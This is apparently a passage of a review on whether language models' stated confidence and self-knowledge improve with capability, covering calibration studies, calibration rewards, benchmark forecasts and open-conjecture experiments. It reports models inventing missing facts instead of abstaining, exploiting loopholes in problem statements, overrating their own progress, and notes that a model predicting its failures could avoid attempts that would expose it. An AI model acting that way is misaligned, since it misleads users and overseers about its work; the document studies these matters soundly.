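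| Task | Measure | Chat model | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | Accuracy | 9.7% | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| | ECE | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| | AUROC | 0.695 | 0.813 | 0.928 |
| GPQA | Accuracy | 39.4% | 62.6% | 63.6% |
| | ECE | 0.411 | 0.217 | 0.174 |
| | AUROC | 0.603 | 0.798 | 0.790 |
| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 5.3% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| | ECE | 0.623 | 0.702 | 0.624 |
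| | AUROC | 0.615 | 0.611 | 0.615 |

Changes in accuracy could explain most of the fall in ECE after imitation, but not the rise in AUROC on maths and science. More surprisingly, reinforcement lowered ECE and raised AUROC on AIME even though accuracy fell by 14 points. This result comes from only 60 problems, each attempted five times, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that reasoning training always damages calibration. On SimpleQA, imitation raised ECE, reinforcement only returned it to its starting level, and AUROC hardly changed.

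### Answering instead of declining

The models that Zeng and colleagues tested almost stopped saying "I don't know". The table shows how many questions each model left unanswered on SimpleQA and FreshQA, another factual test.

| Model family | Chat model | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 14B | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| Qwen, 32B | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | – | 81 |

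The 32-billion-parameter model answered over 2,400 more questions after both steps, but its SimpleQA accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. Nearly all of the change came in the imitation step, so the reward can't be the direct cause in the Qwen models. They imitated reasoning from a model with reasoning training, and may have learned from it to always finish with an answer.

This also makes the SimpleQA calibration scores harder to compare. Zeng and colleagues calculated each model's score only on the questions it attempted. The reasoning models attempted nearly all the questions, while the chat models were more selective.

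*AbstentionBench* tests a related skill, recognising that a question has no definite answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) at Meta assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. Others leave out a necessary fact, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram. A model passes if it withholds a definite answer, for example by pointing out what is missing. Another language model marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 88% of a sample.

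Two open reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, than the chat models they were built from. Abstention also fell on maths and science questions, the subjects in which reasoning models improve most. When a question lacked necessary information, the models often made it up and then solved the resulting problem. Among chat models from 8 to 405 billion parameters, size had almost no effect on abstention, so there is no upward trend in this form of self-knowledge to extrapolate.

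Those two reasoning models also learned mainly by imitation. Tülu 3 provides better evidence about reinforcement learning because its developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that learning from example replies and from human preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those with missing context. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then made abstention worse.

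The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but left it out of the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly concludes that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem has no solution but fail to decline it. In *AbstentionBench*, telling both chat and reasoning models when to abstain made them do so more often, with little loss of precision. Some of the failure therefore comes from a habit of answering rather than an inability to notice the problem.

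Developers' own figures show the same tendency. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o1 made up facts in 16% of cases, the newer o3 in 33% and o4-mini in 48%, according to OpenAI's 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, the safety report published with those models. But o3 also gave more right answers than o1, 59% compared with 47%. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate.

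Later models show that reasoning training need not have this result. In the SimpleQA comparison that OpenAI's researchers used to illustrate grading incentives, GPT-5-mini declined more than half of the questions and o4-mini declined almost none. Both are reasoning models of similar accuracy, so the difference must come from other choices in their training.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Working through a maths problem produces evidence about the answer, such as two methods agreeing or a check failing. However, a model that never learned someone's birthday can't recover it by thinking longer. Yoon and colleagues did find gains on trivia, but their models already got about 70% to 80% of the TriviaQA questions right, so thinking could help them weigh candidates they knew, whereas the Qwen models that Zeng's group tested got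 only 5% to 7% of SimpleQA right.

The studies also use "confidence" for different things. A model can give its answer 30% confidence and still state it, so its calibration can improve while it declines to answer less often. Kirichenko and colleagues measured only whether the final reply abstained, while Yoon's and Zeng's groups asked for a level of confidence. Wang's group used perplexity, which users never see. Two measures can move in opposite directions even in a single experiment. Ma and colleagues found that the average error among answers in overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362 for word probabilities but fell from 0.426 to 0.363 for stated confidence.

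Varying how long a model thinks also differs from varying its training. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at low, medium and high levels of reasoning. On GPQA, more reasoning raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, it raised accuracy only slightly and ECE by much more. This fits the accuracy-controlled comparisons of thinking modes, in which part of the apparent gain in calibration came from getting more answers right.

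Mei and colleagues then kept only the questions that a model got wrong at every setting. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE is the model's average confidence in its wrong answers. It rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from low to high reasoning. When a model can't reach the right answer, more reasoning can make it more confident in a wrong one. Asking a fresh copy of the model to look for flaws in the reasoning improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but worsened it for Claude.

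Reasoning length may explain much of the remaining conflict. The model that Damani and colleagues trained with the ordinary reward wrote only 92 tokens per HotpotQA question on average, and Ma's group turned long thinking off, while Zeng's group allowed up to 32,000 tokens. The studies that found harm may therefore have measured the effect of the reward with little of the benefit of long reasoning. The baselines also differed, since Yoon's and Zeng's groups compared reasoning models with chat models, which post-training had already made overconfident, whereas Damani's group compared a model with its own base version. A direct test would keep the model and reward fixed and vary only how much the model can write.

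### Rewarding accurate confidence

If the reward causes overconfidence, developers can change the reward. Damani and colleagues have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer, and subtract the Brier score from the usual reward. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2.$$

Under reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), a right answer given with 90% confidence gets a reward of 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, and a wrong answer at the same confidence gets −0.81.

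Suppose the true chance that an answer is right is 0.4. If the model says 0.4, the average penalty is

$$0.4 \times (0.4 - 1)^2 + 0.6 \times (0.4 - 0)^2 = 0.144 + 0.096 = 0.24.$$

If it says 0.9, the average penalty is

$$0.4 \times (0.9 - 1)^2 + 0.6 \times (0.9 - 0)^2 = 0.004 + 0.486 = 0.49.$$

The overstatement costs 0.25 more on average, so the model does best by giving its real estimate. The reward must also make a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence a bad choice. If the true chance is $p$, the average reward is

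$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

If the model states its true probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p^2$, which rises with $p$. In the example, an honest attempt scores 0.16 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer scores 0. The best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability.

Not every proper score has this property. Under a logarithmic penalty, an honest model with a 40% chance of being right would earn 0.4 − 0.673 = −0.273 on average. It would do better by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0% confidence. The same holds for any chance below about 65%. The Brier penalty avoids this problem because it never exceeds 1.

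The table compares the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with versions trained on HotpotQA. The classifier is a second language model trained to predict whether the ordinary-reward model's answers were right.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six unfamiliar tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
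| Ordinary reward with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward nearly removed miscalibration on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. Calibration and AUROC also improved on unfamiliar tasks, including maths, science and trivia. The rise in AUROC means the model had learned something about recognising its mistakes and had not just become less confident. Still, an ECE of 0.21 is high, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

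The training reward mattered more than telling the model to analyze its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the ordinary-reward model to write an uncertainty analysis, its ECE on unfamiliar tasks fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.26 even without writing one.

### Later variants and the cost in accuracy

Newer studies find that calibration rewards can make models less capable. On the 2024 AIME problems, Ma and colleagues measured 40.0% accuracy with ordinary training and 32.8% with RLCR, although ECE was lower with RLCR (0.224 against 0.515). AIME has only 30 problems a year. Across all five maths sets, average accuracy was 57.4% with ordinary training and 56.5% with RLCR, which did better on the three easier sets and worse on the two AIME sets.

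The reward formula may explain this. At a stated confidence of $q$, a right answer earns $2q - q^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$, a difference of $2q$. When a model gives 10% confidence to its attempts at a hard problem, the difference is only 0.2, compared with 1 under the ordinary reward. GRPO's rescaling within each group offsets some of this, but the signal for success on hard problems may still be weaker.

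Ma and colleagues give a different explanation. A calibration reward acts on the whole reply, including the reasoning. If an overconfident model's more confident replies are more often correct, training it to give fewer confident replies will also make correct replies less likely. Their alternative, DCPO, therefore rewards the reasoning only for a correct answer and the stated confidence only for calibration. It also scores each stated confidence partly against the share of the group's attempts that were correct, which is less noisy than a single outcome. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy on the five maths sets with an ECE of 0.128.

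In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested another variant by training three models on maths problems, then evaluating them on maths and on six unfamiliar sets of factual and reasoning questions.

| Model | Training | Maths accuracy | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar ECE | Unfamiliar AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 41.2% | 43.5% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| | Ordinary reward | 56.9% | 47.6% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
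| | RLCR | 54.8% | 46.0% | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| | RL-ARC | 56.5% | 47.3% | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | None | 55.6% | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| | Ordinary reward | 66.6% | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | RLCR | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| | RL-ARC | 66.1% | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |
| Llama 8B | None | 33.2% | 46.0% | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| | Ordinary reward | 59.5% | 40.5% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| | RLCR | 52.1% | 42.1% | 0.28 | 0.64 |
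| | RL-ARC | 56.7% | 43.3% | 0.19 | 0.64 |

RLCR lowered maths accuracy by between 0.6 points, for Qwen3, and 7.4 points, for Llama, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Ordinary training lowered AUROC on unfamiliar tasks in all three models, and RLCR brought it back to roughly where it had started. The large improvement in calibration therefore came mostly from correcting the overall level of confidence. Damani and colleagues did find a gain in discrimination after training on HotpotQA, where missing paragraphs gave the model regular practice in noticing that it lacked information.

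RL-ARC trains a model to state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises a right answer if the two confidences differ, and a wrong answer if confidence in the reasoning was high. With these extra penalties, stating its true confidence no longer maximises a model's expected reward. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right should state 40% confidence in its answer. Some of RL-ARC's lower calibration error may come from this incentive to understate confidence, which improves calibration in an overconfident model but would worsen it in a well-calibrated one.

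Given these results, premise 3 depends on what developers reward. Ordinary right-or-wrong rewards can remove most of the information in a small model's stated confidence, while calibration rewards can preserve it and sometimes add to it. But calibration rewards need an answer key during training. Those used by Damani's group and by Lee and Lee still left average errors of 0.16 to 0.28 on questions unlike the training problems. Those experiments also used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading commercial systems.

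## Predicting success on tasks at the limit of ability

Premise 4 is that gains in self-knowledge hold on harder tasks, including tasks whose answers nobody can check. Researchers can test part of this by giving a model tasks it often fails, asking it to estimate its chance of success, and comparing that forecast with the result. The tasks range from exam questions that the best models of their day failed to open problems in mathematics. Nobody knows the answer to an open problem when the model makes its forecast, but a proof can settle it afterwards.

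### Calibration on a very hard exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, collected 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 experts in over a hundred subjects. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Every question has a known answer, and each model gives its answer with a confidence from 0% to 100%. The exam's calibration error squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

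$$\mathrm{RMS\ error} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\,(\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m)^2}$$

Root mean square (RMS) error gives large gaps more weight than ECE does, so it is never smaller than the ECE for the same bins. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test on 398 research-level problems in theoretical computer science, uses the same measure.

The eight models in the 2025 paper got between 2.7% and 13.4% of the questions right, with calibration errors from 73% to 89%. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the original exam and on a version with many faulty questions and answers repaired. The table shows each developer's most accurate model from each paper.

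| Models, 2025 and 2026 | Accuracy, 2025 | Error, 2025 | Accuracy, 2026 | Error, 2026 | Accuracy, repaired exam | Error, repaired exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, GPT-5.2 | 13.4% | 80% | 33.4% | 45% | 43.3% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.1% | 84% | 39.0% | 40% | 46.8% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, Gemini 3 Pro | 6.6% | 82% | 40.4% | 56% | 48.2% | 49% |
| Grok 2, Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.0% | 87% | 19.9% | 73% | 29.0% | 63% |
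| DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.5% | 73% | 24.9% | 56% | 36.4% | 46% |

If a model gave every question the same confidence, each extra point of accuracy would reduce its error by one point. OpenAI's error on the original exam fell by 35 points while accuracy rose by 20, and Anthropic's fell by 44 while accuracy rose by 35. Those models probably became more realistic as well as more accurate. For the other three developers, error fell by less than accuracy rose, or by about the same amount. The comparison is rough because the 2026 scores exclude questions with images, while three of the five 2025 scores include them.

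Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro got similar shares of the questions right on the repaired exam, but Gemini's calibration error was 17 points higher, so accuracy can't explain the difference in their calibration.

The way Phan and colleagues chose questions exaggerates the early errors. They tested every proposed question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. On an exam made only of the 200 it missed, it would still give 80% confidence but get almost none right. Newer models were not used in this filtering, so some of the improvement since 2025 may come from the filter affecting them less.

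Faulty questions also made models look overconfident, because a model that confidently gives the right answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. Zhai and colleagues found 668 of the 2,500 questions sound, repaired 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. On questions where they changed the problem or the answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. Human experts made the final decisions about repairs, but language models proposed some of the corrections, which may have shifted the key towards answers that models tend to give. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes some of the models they tested.

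Some newer models still make most of their mistakes with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies as agents that could take a series of actions before answering questions. In the tests with buried evidence, models gave 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) with more than 80% confidence and only 15 with less than 50%. Models can also be underconfident. On the questions that ffrench-Constant and colleagues designed to be unknowable, models usually reported 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, but were right far more often.

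Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could get every question wrong and still have a calibration error of zero if it gave each answer 0% confidence. Researchers also need to measure discrimination to find out whether models can tell easy tasks from hopeless ones.

### Forecasts before coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured both on 1,140 Python programming tasks. They showed a model each task, told it not to solve the task yet, and asked for the probability that it would succeed in one attempt. The prompt warned that a failure after a confident forecast would be a very costly mistake. The model attempted the task in a separate conversation.

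The experiments tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, with each family ordered by its models' scores on four tests of general ability. The models' hidden reasoning was turned off, because a model could otherwise solve the task there before giving its forecast.

Every model overestimated its success rate, but most models' confidence estimates still predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC appeared to improve. The Llama and GPT families showed neither trend. Most Claude models also had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so the Claude family was partly catching up.

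This is weak support for premise 4. If more capable models automatically made better forecasts, forecasts should have improved in more than one model family. But we can't tell from the experiment how reasoning models forecast when they have time to think about a task first.

### Decisions when failure costs money

Barkan and colleagues then attached gains and losses to the forecasts. A model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program or lost $1 for a faulty one. It saw the result of every contract it accepted before deciding on the next.

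The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all $2^9 = 512$ possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the contracts were good. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn 50 cents per contract. Because all the models had the same result on each task, a model could do well by recognising which tasks are hard in general, so the results show little about whether a model knows its own particular limits.

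No model lowered its forecasts to the true success rate after failing. After eight contracts, every model still gave an average chance of success above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its decisions and made almost no profit. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more by the ninth contract than at the start because they accepted fewer contracts, while their AUROC rose only slightly. More capable models tended to learn better from experience, although Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

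A model can earn more in this way without becoming a better judge. If it accepts a share $s$ of the solvable tasks and a share $f$ of the unsolvable ones, its average profit per contract is

$$\frac{s - f}{2}.$$

Suppose a model accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 80% of the unsolvable ones, and earns 7.5 cents per contract. With a stricter cut-off on the same forecasts, it might accept 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and earn 20 cents per contract.

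The models' decisions mostly fitted their own forecasts. For each level of past profit, Barkan and colleagues looked for a threshold above which a model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. Such thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. At the threshold $p_T$, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w),$$

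where $w$ is its profit so far and $u$ is the value it places on a given profit. If a model with no profit yet has a threshold of 70%, and we set $u(0) = 0$ and $u(1) = 1$, then $u(-1) = -0.7/0.3 \approx -2.3$. Losing a dollar counts for more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense, which offset some of their overconfidence.

The offset was too small. A model that gives itself an 80% chance on tasks it solves half the time will accept them under a 70% threshold, which is the right decision given its estimate. Improving the decision rule would not help much, because the error is in the forecast.

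Barkan and colleagues take the match between forecasts and decisions as evidence that models report the confidence they act on. This evidence is weaker because models had to give the percentage and then the decision in a single reply, so a model could have made its decision agree with the number it had just written. The work also matters for safety, because a model that can predict its failures can avoid attempts that would expose it.

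### Confidence during long tasks

A model gathers evidence about its chances as it works through a long task, so Barkan and colleagues expected its forecasts to improve. They gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls (commands that a model runs on a computer) per task. The model estimated its chance of success after each call and again after submitting its work.

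All ten models were overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest, became much less overconfident as it worked, while every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. AUROC was clearly higher after the task than after the first call for only four models.

The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence at first rose faster on tasks they would go on to solve than on tasks they would fail, which separated the two groups, but confidence on the failed tasks eventually caught up. Several Sonnet models did much better when asked to reflect on the work they had submitted.

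The reasoning models were no less overconfident than the others and no better at distinguishing successes from failures. In experiments by Yoon's group, longer reasoning made stated confidence more accurate on question answering. Software repair may offer fewer reliable signs of success during the work, because a change can look finished and still fail hidden tests.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, where they asked agents for their chances of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Forecasts made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than an ordinary review afterwards, though the difference was not always statistically significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.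 If more evidence makes an agent's judgement worse, the agent is probably reading its own progress too favourably.

### Forecasts about open mathematical problems

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested forecasts on unsolved problems. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. The conjectures had to come from geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes such as soap films. To stop the model from choosing only easy targets, they asked for 50 little-known problems and 50 that specialists would be more likely to recognise.

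The model made its forecasts on 12 August 2026. Until 1 September, copies of it worked on all 100 problems with web search, computation and other copies as reviewers. The research team included specialists in the field who could judge the results. The team also had the solutions in a form that Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, could verify.

Thirteen problems turned out to be unsuitable. Eight already had solutions when the model made its forecasts. The model had solved two of these while drawing up the list, and other people had solved the other six, five of which the model had wrongly listed as open. Three more did not state a clear true-or-false question.

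In the last two cases, the model found a loophole in the question. One question allowed a parameter to be zero, in which case every function satisfies the equation. The other left out a condition that the original conjecture required. The model's answers were correct for the questions as written but did not solve the problems that mathematicians cared about.

Of the 87 valid problems, the model solved 9, or 10.3% (95% confidence interval 5.5% to 18.5%). Its average forecast was 61.7%, which implied about 54 solutions.

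| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every problem or the 0.093 from forecasting 10.3% on every problem. But the forecasts did contain some information. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more (23.5%) and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%).

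That information improved the Brier score far less than the error in level worsened it. Calculated from the table, the reliability term is about 0.267, resolution is 0.010 and uncertainty is 0.093. Replacing each forecast with the true success rate of its row would have given a score of 0.083, only about a tenth better than forecasting 10.3% every time.

Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. Its most confident forecast among the valid problems was 90%, for a problem about a curved surface in higher dimensions. The model reduced that problem to a set of inequalities that it could not prove. It reduced another problem, which it had rated at 85%, to the signs of two numbers and got no further. Its forecasts seem to have depended much more on whether it could identify a route to a solution than on whether it could finish the proof.

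### How strong the evidence from the conjectures is

The overconfidence is hard to doubt, because even the upper end of the interval, 18.5%, is far below the lowest forecast the model could give. The study covers only one model in one field, so it cannot show whether stronger models do better.

The way Khaitan and colleagues built the list does not explain the model's overconfidence. They selected problems by the model's forecasts, and if those forecasts are well calibrated, the model will solve about 60% of the problems it gave a 60% chance, even if the list contains no problems with lower forecasts. The exam's designers instead selected by outcome, keeping questions that models had failed, which makes even a perfect forecaster look overconfident.

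The missing forecasts below 50% also limit the result because the study could observe only the top of the model's range. A model whose estimates are right on average but very noisy will overestimate its chances on most problems at the top of its range and underestimate them on many at the bottom. Anyone who asks a model to choose its own projects will face the same bias toward overestimates.

The ranking is much less certain because it depends on nine successes, which came from about six separate ideas. One argument solved two linked problems and another solved three. Resampling groups of related problems gave a 95% interval for AUROC of 0.407 to 0.906, which includes chance (0.5). That calculation used 92 problems, including five that the main analysis left out. Among the 46 little-known problems in that set, AUROC was 0.730. The model solved only one of the 46 better-known problems, and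 had given it a 50% chance, the lowest value possible.

The result also depends on what counts as a solution. Counting the two loophole answers as successes lowers AUROC from 0.718 to 0.660 on the same 92 problems.

Khaitan and colleagues do not specify how much effort the model spent on each problem. If it worked longer on the problems it rated highly, its forecasts may have helped cause the results. They also did not set a fixed budget, and a probability of success means little without one. They acknowledge in an appendix that unequal effort could explain part of the ranking, and that the results therefore do not establish a saving in compute.

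The machine-checked proofs also assume certain geometric facts, because Lean's library does not yet include some of the geometry that these problems use. The paper's abstract mentions this for "a couple of questions", but its inventory of the proofs marks none of the nine solutions as free of such assumptions. Many of the assumptions are standard results, so relying on them does not make the solutions wrong. If any solution were wrong, the model's success rate would be even lower, and the ranking could look better or worse.

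### When a good ranking is enough

A model's estimates of its chances of success can be badly wrong as probabilities and still help in choosing which tasks to try, as long as it succeeds more often on tasks with higher estimates.

Once someone has decided how much effort to put in, such forecasts can help them choose where to direct it. A mathematician with time to follow up 17 of the 87 conjectures would have got four solutions by taking the ones the model rated highest, compared with an average of fewer than two by choosing at random. Similarly, a firm that can check only a fixed number of answers can start with the ones that have the lowest confidence.

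Deciding whether to attempt a problem requires the actual probability of success. Suppose each attempt costs $200 and each solution is worth $1,000, so an attempt pays off on average if the chance of success is above 20%. The model's forecasts are above 20% for every problem.

| Which problems to attempt | Attempts | Solved | Forecast profit | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 87 | 9 | about $36,300 | −$8,400 |
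| Those rated 75% or more | 17 | 4 | about $10,100 | $600 |

The ranking would have turned a loss into a small profit, but only with a cut-off far above the 20% chance needed to break even. Cut-offs of 70% and 80% would also have made a profit, while one of 60% would have lost $2,000. The forecasts alone don't show where to set the cut-off. They would also mislead anyone comparing the model with an alternative. If a human specialist had a 30% chance of solving a typical problem, the forecasts would favour the model, which solved about 10%.

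Past results can correct the level of a model's confidence, as with the imaginary Model B, but doing this for a real model takes many graded results. The model solved three of the eight conjectures it gave an 80% to 89% chance of solving, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 14% to 69%.

A correction also has to come from similar tasks. On the exam, GPT-5.2's calibration error was 36% with the repaired questions and 45% with the originals, so even the quality of the questions changed the gap between confidence and accuracy. Applying a correction learned on ordinary programming tasks to open conjectures assumes that this gap stays the same as tasks get harder. That assumption would fail for a model that gives almost every task the same high confidence, because its accuracy would fall while its confidence stayed high.

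## Confidence on questions people cannot check

Past results can correct a model's confidence only if someone has graded them. Premise 4 also covers tasks whose answers no person can judge, which can mean three different things.

A computer can sometimes check an answer that people can't. Lean, for example, can confirm every step of a proof that would take a mathematician months to read. Nobody can check a forecast of next year's election today, but anyone will be able to afterwards. Other answers never get a label that anyone has good reason to trust. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. People could run the program, but they couldn't reliably tell whether it was safe or whether the assistant had answered questions about it honestly.

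Researchers are unable to measure calibration and discrimination directly only when they cannot label the answers right or wrong. They can compare confidence with results for machine-checked proofs and forecasts, although doing so may be slow or expensive. A future system's self-knowledge could therefore be well measured in formal mathematics but unmeasured on the safety of its own code.

### What checking costs

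Suppose a model gives 99.9% confidence to a large class of answers, and someone checks $n$ of them at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $e$, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-e)^n$. The highest error rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So with no errors in $n$ answers, the error rate is below about $3/n$ at 95% confidence.

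| Accuracy to support | Error-free answers needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 30 |
| 99% | about 300 |
| 99.9% | about 3,000 |
| 99.99% | about 30,000 |

Supporting a claim of 99.9% accuracy takes about 3,000 checked answers if all are correct, and about 4,700 if one is wrong. If one expert needs a working day to check each answer, 3,000 checks take about twelve years.

The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every error. If the checker misses a share $m$ of the wrong answers, the limit becomes $3/(n(1-m))$, so a checker who misses half of them needs 6,000 answers with no detected errors instead of 3,000. Larger models make subtler mistakes, which raises $m$. For errors that no checker can recognise, $m$ is 1 and no number of checks is enough.

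The result applies only to the kind of question in the sample. Suppose people can check 60% of the questions in some field, and 3,000 checked answers with no errors put the error rate on those questions below 0.1%. The other 40% could have any error rate, so the checks show only that no more than about 40% of all the answers are wrong. A stronger conclusion requires the assumption that the model does as well on the questions people can't check.

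That assumption is doubtful because questions people can check differ from those they can't in ways that affect the model. If people can check an answer, they usually know how to answer the question, so the training text is likely to include similar questions with good answers. Human raters could also tell right answers from wrong ones during post-training. The model has less of both kinds of help on questions people can't check.

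### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it judged significant enough.

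Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports a repository figure showing that about 42% of OpenAI's main results had a formal proof in Lean. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a Retraction Watch report in which a company representative said that about half the results were published without full verification. Either way, checking about half or more of the results depended on people reading them.

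Errors came to light within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated a central argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims in some of them. Fakti reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's later article credits outside experts. Neither outlet says whether the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean proofs, so the episode doesn't directly show that the errors were confined to the unformalised results.

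The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total. Some of the revisions may have been minor, but few people had read the manuscripts by then, so the share with real errors could be much higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but he also expected some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found that only one had a formal proof, so the share with formal proofs, 42% overall, may vary widely between fields.

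The release provides evidence about how often the model is wrong, but very little about whether its confidence is lower when it is wrong. None of these outlets mentions a confidence level for each result. Sutherland also argued that OpenAI should publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. A calibration study would need to record the model's confidence in each proof before anyone tried to formalise it, and count the failures as well as the successes. The study of open conjectures in geometric analysis worked in much this way.

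Counting only the results with Lean proofs would be misleading, because a completed Lean proof is a right answer almost by definition. A missing proof could mean that the argument is wrong, that nobody has tried to formalise it, or that Lean's library lacks the necessary mathematics. The machine-checked answers therefore include hardly any mistakes to compare with the right answers, and measuring discrimination requires that comparison.

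Lean also checks only the formal version of a proof. In September 2026, OpenAI published a Lean proof with its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. If so, the Lean check supports the claim that the problem is solved but does not verify the written argument. The loophole answers in the conjecture study show that a formal question can also differ from the one mathematicians meant to ask.

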